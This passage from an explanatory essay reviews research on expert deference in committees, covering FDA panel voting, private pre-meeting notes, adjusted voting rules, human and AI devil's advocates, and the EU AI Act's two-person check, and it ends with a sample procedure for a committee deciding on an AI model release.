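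Members also discussed more varied subjects after the change, as measured by software that places words with similar meanings close together and calculates how widely the words of each meeting are spread. They shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to each other. Statistically, the greater variety of subjects accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity.

The researchers attribute this to reduced free-riding. A member who will hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before voting can wait for them. If everyone votes at once, she has to ask her questions during the discussion.

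The table shows what later happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved.

| Later problem | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| The drug got its first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| The FDA strengthened an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

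The committees recommended 72 percent of drugs after the change and 67 percent before, so they didn't achieve this by rejecting more drugs. But newer drugs had less time to cause problems, and once the researchers allowed for that, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Nobody can tell how many good drugs the committees rejected.

All the committees also switched on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest at around the same time. The main results held in an analysis of only the three years on either side of the change. This is good evidence for an easy remedy, though weaker than a randomised experiment would give.

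Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once, which may be because early speakers have more chance to persuade the rest. On a committee with a designated expert, the chair could therefore ask the expert to speak last.

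### Writing down a view before the expert speaks

FDA advisers vote after a long discussion, so their experience doesn't show what happens when members record a view before hearing the expert. On the battery committee, each member could read the papers and send the chair a private note with a verdict, a level of confidence and any fact the others might not know. The head of purchasing would then have to mention the factory move or leave it out before he learned that the chemist was satisfied.

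The chair would also see from the notes where members disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found that dissent helps groups decide better when each member holds different facts. A chair who knows from the notes that two members lean towards delay can ask them why, whereas without the notes she might see only agreement.

The drawback is that everyone has to do the reading, and some people may cling to a view once they have written it down. Keeping the notes private until after the vote should make this less likely. The committee also shouldn't treat the notes as votes, because members write them before hearing each other's facts. If all four of the chemist's colleagues favour delay in their notes and then change their minds after her explanation, she may simply have answered their worries.

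### Telling only some members what the expert thinks

Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest a more drastic remedy for the obedience they saw in Edinburgh, which is to show the expert's opinion to only a few members. The others can't follow advice they haven't heard. The best number of members to tell is the largest whole number that is no greater than

log(q/(1 − q)) / log(p/(1 − p))

where q is the expert's accuracy and p is each member's. Suppose a committee has five members who are each right 65 percent of the time and an outside expert who is right 80 percent of the time. The formula gives 2.24, so two members should hear the expert. If those two follow the advice and the other three vote on their own evidence, the committee is right 82 percent of the time. It would be right 80 percent of the time if everyone followed the expert and 76 percent if nobody heard the advice.

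If the expert is right 95 percent of the time, the formula gives 4.8. That is more than half the committee, so the expert's opinion should decide the vote and there is no reason to hide it.

Kawamura and Vlaseros didn't test this proposal in their experiment. If members instead agreed in advance who would follow the advice, nobody would have to keep it secret, but the other members would have to vote as if they hadn't heard it, even if they believed it.

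Both versions suit an outside adviser's report better than a discussion with a colleague. If three members of the battery committee never heard the chemist's reasoning, they couldn't tell her what was wrong with it, and she would never learn about the new factory. For most boards, that loss would probably outweigh the gain of 2 percentage points.

### Changing the number of votes needed

Shuo Liu's *Voting with public information* proposes letting everyone hear the expert and adjusting the voting rule so that the number of votes an option needs depends on what the expert recommends and how reliable the expert is.

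The members of the committee of seven are each right 65 percent of the time, and their expert is right 70 percent of the time. The committee should overrule the expert only if at least five members have evidence against the recommendation. A rule of Liu's kind would therefore let the expert's option win with three votes but require five for the other option. Because the rule already accounts for the expert's opinion, members can vote purely on their own evidence.

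A member's vote decides the result only when two of the other six have voted for the expert's option and four against it. In that situation, if her own evidence supports the expert's option, that option is right about 56 percent of the time. If her evidence goes against it, the other option is right about 73 percent of the time. She therefore does best to vote on her own evidence, whereas under ordinary majority rule she would do better to side with the expert.

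When the members all want the same outcome, this procedure in theory uses all of the committee's information, but somebody has to estimate the expert's accuracy numerically. An option could also win with a minority of the votes, which conflicts with the ordinary majority rule for Delaware boards. A company might therefore have to use the adjusted count only as a guide before the formal vote.

The rule would also backfire if members kept deferring out of habit, because the expert could then control the committee with three deferential members instead of the four needed under majority rule.

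### Does it help to appoint a devil's advocate?

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against its preferred option, whatever that person really thinks. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes an early experiment in which groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from the other three members but actually came from the researchers.

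Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report an experiment in which two of the supposed group members agreed with the participant that a sum should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, but the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

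In an experiment, Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to believe the opposite, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

A chair who knows that the head of customer service has doubts should ask him to state them as his own. If she makes him the official devil's advocate, his colleagues may discount what he says even though he means it.

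A devil's advocate may still help a group that already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports on groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. People in this situation often keep putting money into a losing option, but groups did so less when they had both a devil's advocate and members who had started with different preferences.

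In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a more demanding exercise. At one investment firm, people who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. This sounds more useful than ten minutes of role-play, but it is one firm's practice, and the writer can include only the problems he finds. A finance director who wrote such a memo about the battery pack might never discover that the factory had changed.

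### An AI that disagrees

A group can have an AI model play devil's advocate so that no member has to risk their career or offend colleagues by doing it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added one to groups that were already getting advice from another AI. It argued against either that advice or the majority's view, and in some versions members could argue back. They found some evidence that groups followed the advice more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged it. Members didn't generally find the task much more work.

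That is encouraging, because groups in an earlier experiment by the same team accepted wrong advice more often than individuals did. But in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate that always objected made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. An AI that offered analysis without a recommendation made people less likely to accept wrong advice or reject right advice, but only when it was performing poorly.

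Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to help people who disagree with more powerful colleagues. They formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, after every eight chat messages, an AI asked a question that challenged the majority. The atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one participant said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

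In the other version, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues focused on participation and how people felt, so their results don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

Anonymity also makes it harder to question someone who knows a decisive fact. If an AI anonymously told the battery committee that the supplier had changed factories, the chemist wouldn't know whom to ask for details.

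### When does a second check help?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. It requires a second check only for those that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

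Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Suppose one careful checker catches 80 percent of wrong matches. If two people are equally careful and make independent mistakes, together they catch 96 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is checking too, and catches only half, together they catch 75 percent, which is less than one careful checker would catch. The pair is an improvement only if each person still catches more than about 55 percent.

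With a second check, people also reject more of the AI's correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the pair rejects almost 10 percent. That may be acceptable where a wrong match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but not where a mistake is harmless and easy to reverse.

The word "separately" in Article 14 matters because a second checker who sees the first one's approval may only be confirming that her colleague is usually reliable. An organisation can reduce this risk by recording each person's answer before showing them the other's. It could also mix in matches it knows are wrong and see who catches them, since people tend to loaf less when others can judge their individual work.

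Adding a second expert, such as the one who joined OpenAI's safety committee, may not help. If each expert assumes that the other has checked the difficult part, the committee may be more confident but less well informed than it was with one expert.

### Training, and evidence before verdicts

Basic training might also reduce over-deference. In Edinburgh, people voted on their own evidence about twice as often if they understood how accurate a group of mediocre judges can be. But Kawamura and Vlaseros didn't teach anyone this, and those who understood it may have differed in other ways. A direct test would give half the committees a short lesson before voting.

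Board members need enough training to ask useful questions, such as whether staff tested the version of the product that customers will receive. But a lawyer who has taken a two-day course on AI might begin to overrule the specialist on technical points, so the training should also teach members which questions they can't judge.

The expert can also circulate evidence before giving a verdict. This kind of help worked best in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. A chemist could send her colleagues the test results and a list of what the laboratory didn't test, and save her recommendation for the meeting. This takes her more time, and her colleagues may misread some of the results, but they can ask her about them before they vote.

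### A procedure for releasing an AI model

Suppose a five-member committee at an AI company must decide whether to release a new model. Its members are an AI-safety researcher (the designated expert), a security specialist, a child psychologist, a lawyer and a former finance chief, who chairs the committee. They could follow the steps in the table.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. Two weeks before the meeting, the chair gives each member a field to answer for and tells everyone who has which. | **Experimental support.** Groups in the murder-mystery experiment shared more facts and chose better. |
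| 2. Staff send out the test results, the gaps in the tests and the exact question for the vote, without a recommendation. | **Partial experimental support**, from individuals advised by AI. |
| 3. Each member sends the secretary a private note with a verdict, a level of confidence and any fact the others may lack. | **Indirect experimental support.** Dissent helps groups, but the experiments described here didn't test the notes. |
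| 4. The secretary reads out the facts but not the verdicts, and the safety researcher says which ones matter. | **No direct test.** |
| 5. The researcher gives a recommendation and an estimate of the risk. An outside assessor presents a separately written opinion. | **Partial experimental support**, from debates in which the judge knew less than the advisers. |
| 6. Anyone who disagrees makes the case in person. If nobody does, one member presents a written case for delay. | **Experimental support** for sincere dissent, but not for the written case. |
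| 7. Everyone votes at the same moment and then explains their vote. | **Support from real committees**, in a before-and-after comparison without a control group. |
| 8. Six months later, the secretary compares the notes, the votes and what happened after the release. | **No direct test**, but it would give the committee evidence of its own over-deference. |

Suppose the safety researcher favours release in their note. The child psychologist favours delay, because staff tested the model only in short conversations and teenagers may talk to it for hours. The security specialist writes that business customers will connect the model to their email, which the tests didn't cover.

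When the secretary reads out these facts, the researcher explains that staff tested the email connection last week and shows the results. But she hadn't thought about long conversations, and she agrees that the model might behave differently in them. The outside assessor hasn't tested them either. The committee votes four to one to delay the release for ten days. The lawyer votes against the delay because he considers the existing safeguards sufficient.

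If the new tests find no problem and the researcher again recommends release, her colleagues have good reason to accept her estimate of the remaining risk, but they should still decide for themselves whether that risk is acceptable.

The whole procedure would be excessive for a minor update. The committee could keep the private notes and the simultaneous vote, which take little time, and leave out the outside assessor and the written case for delay.
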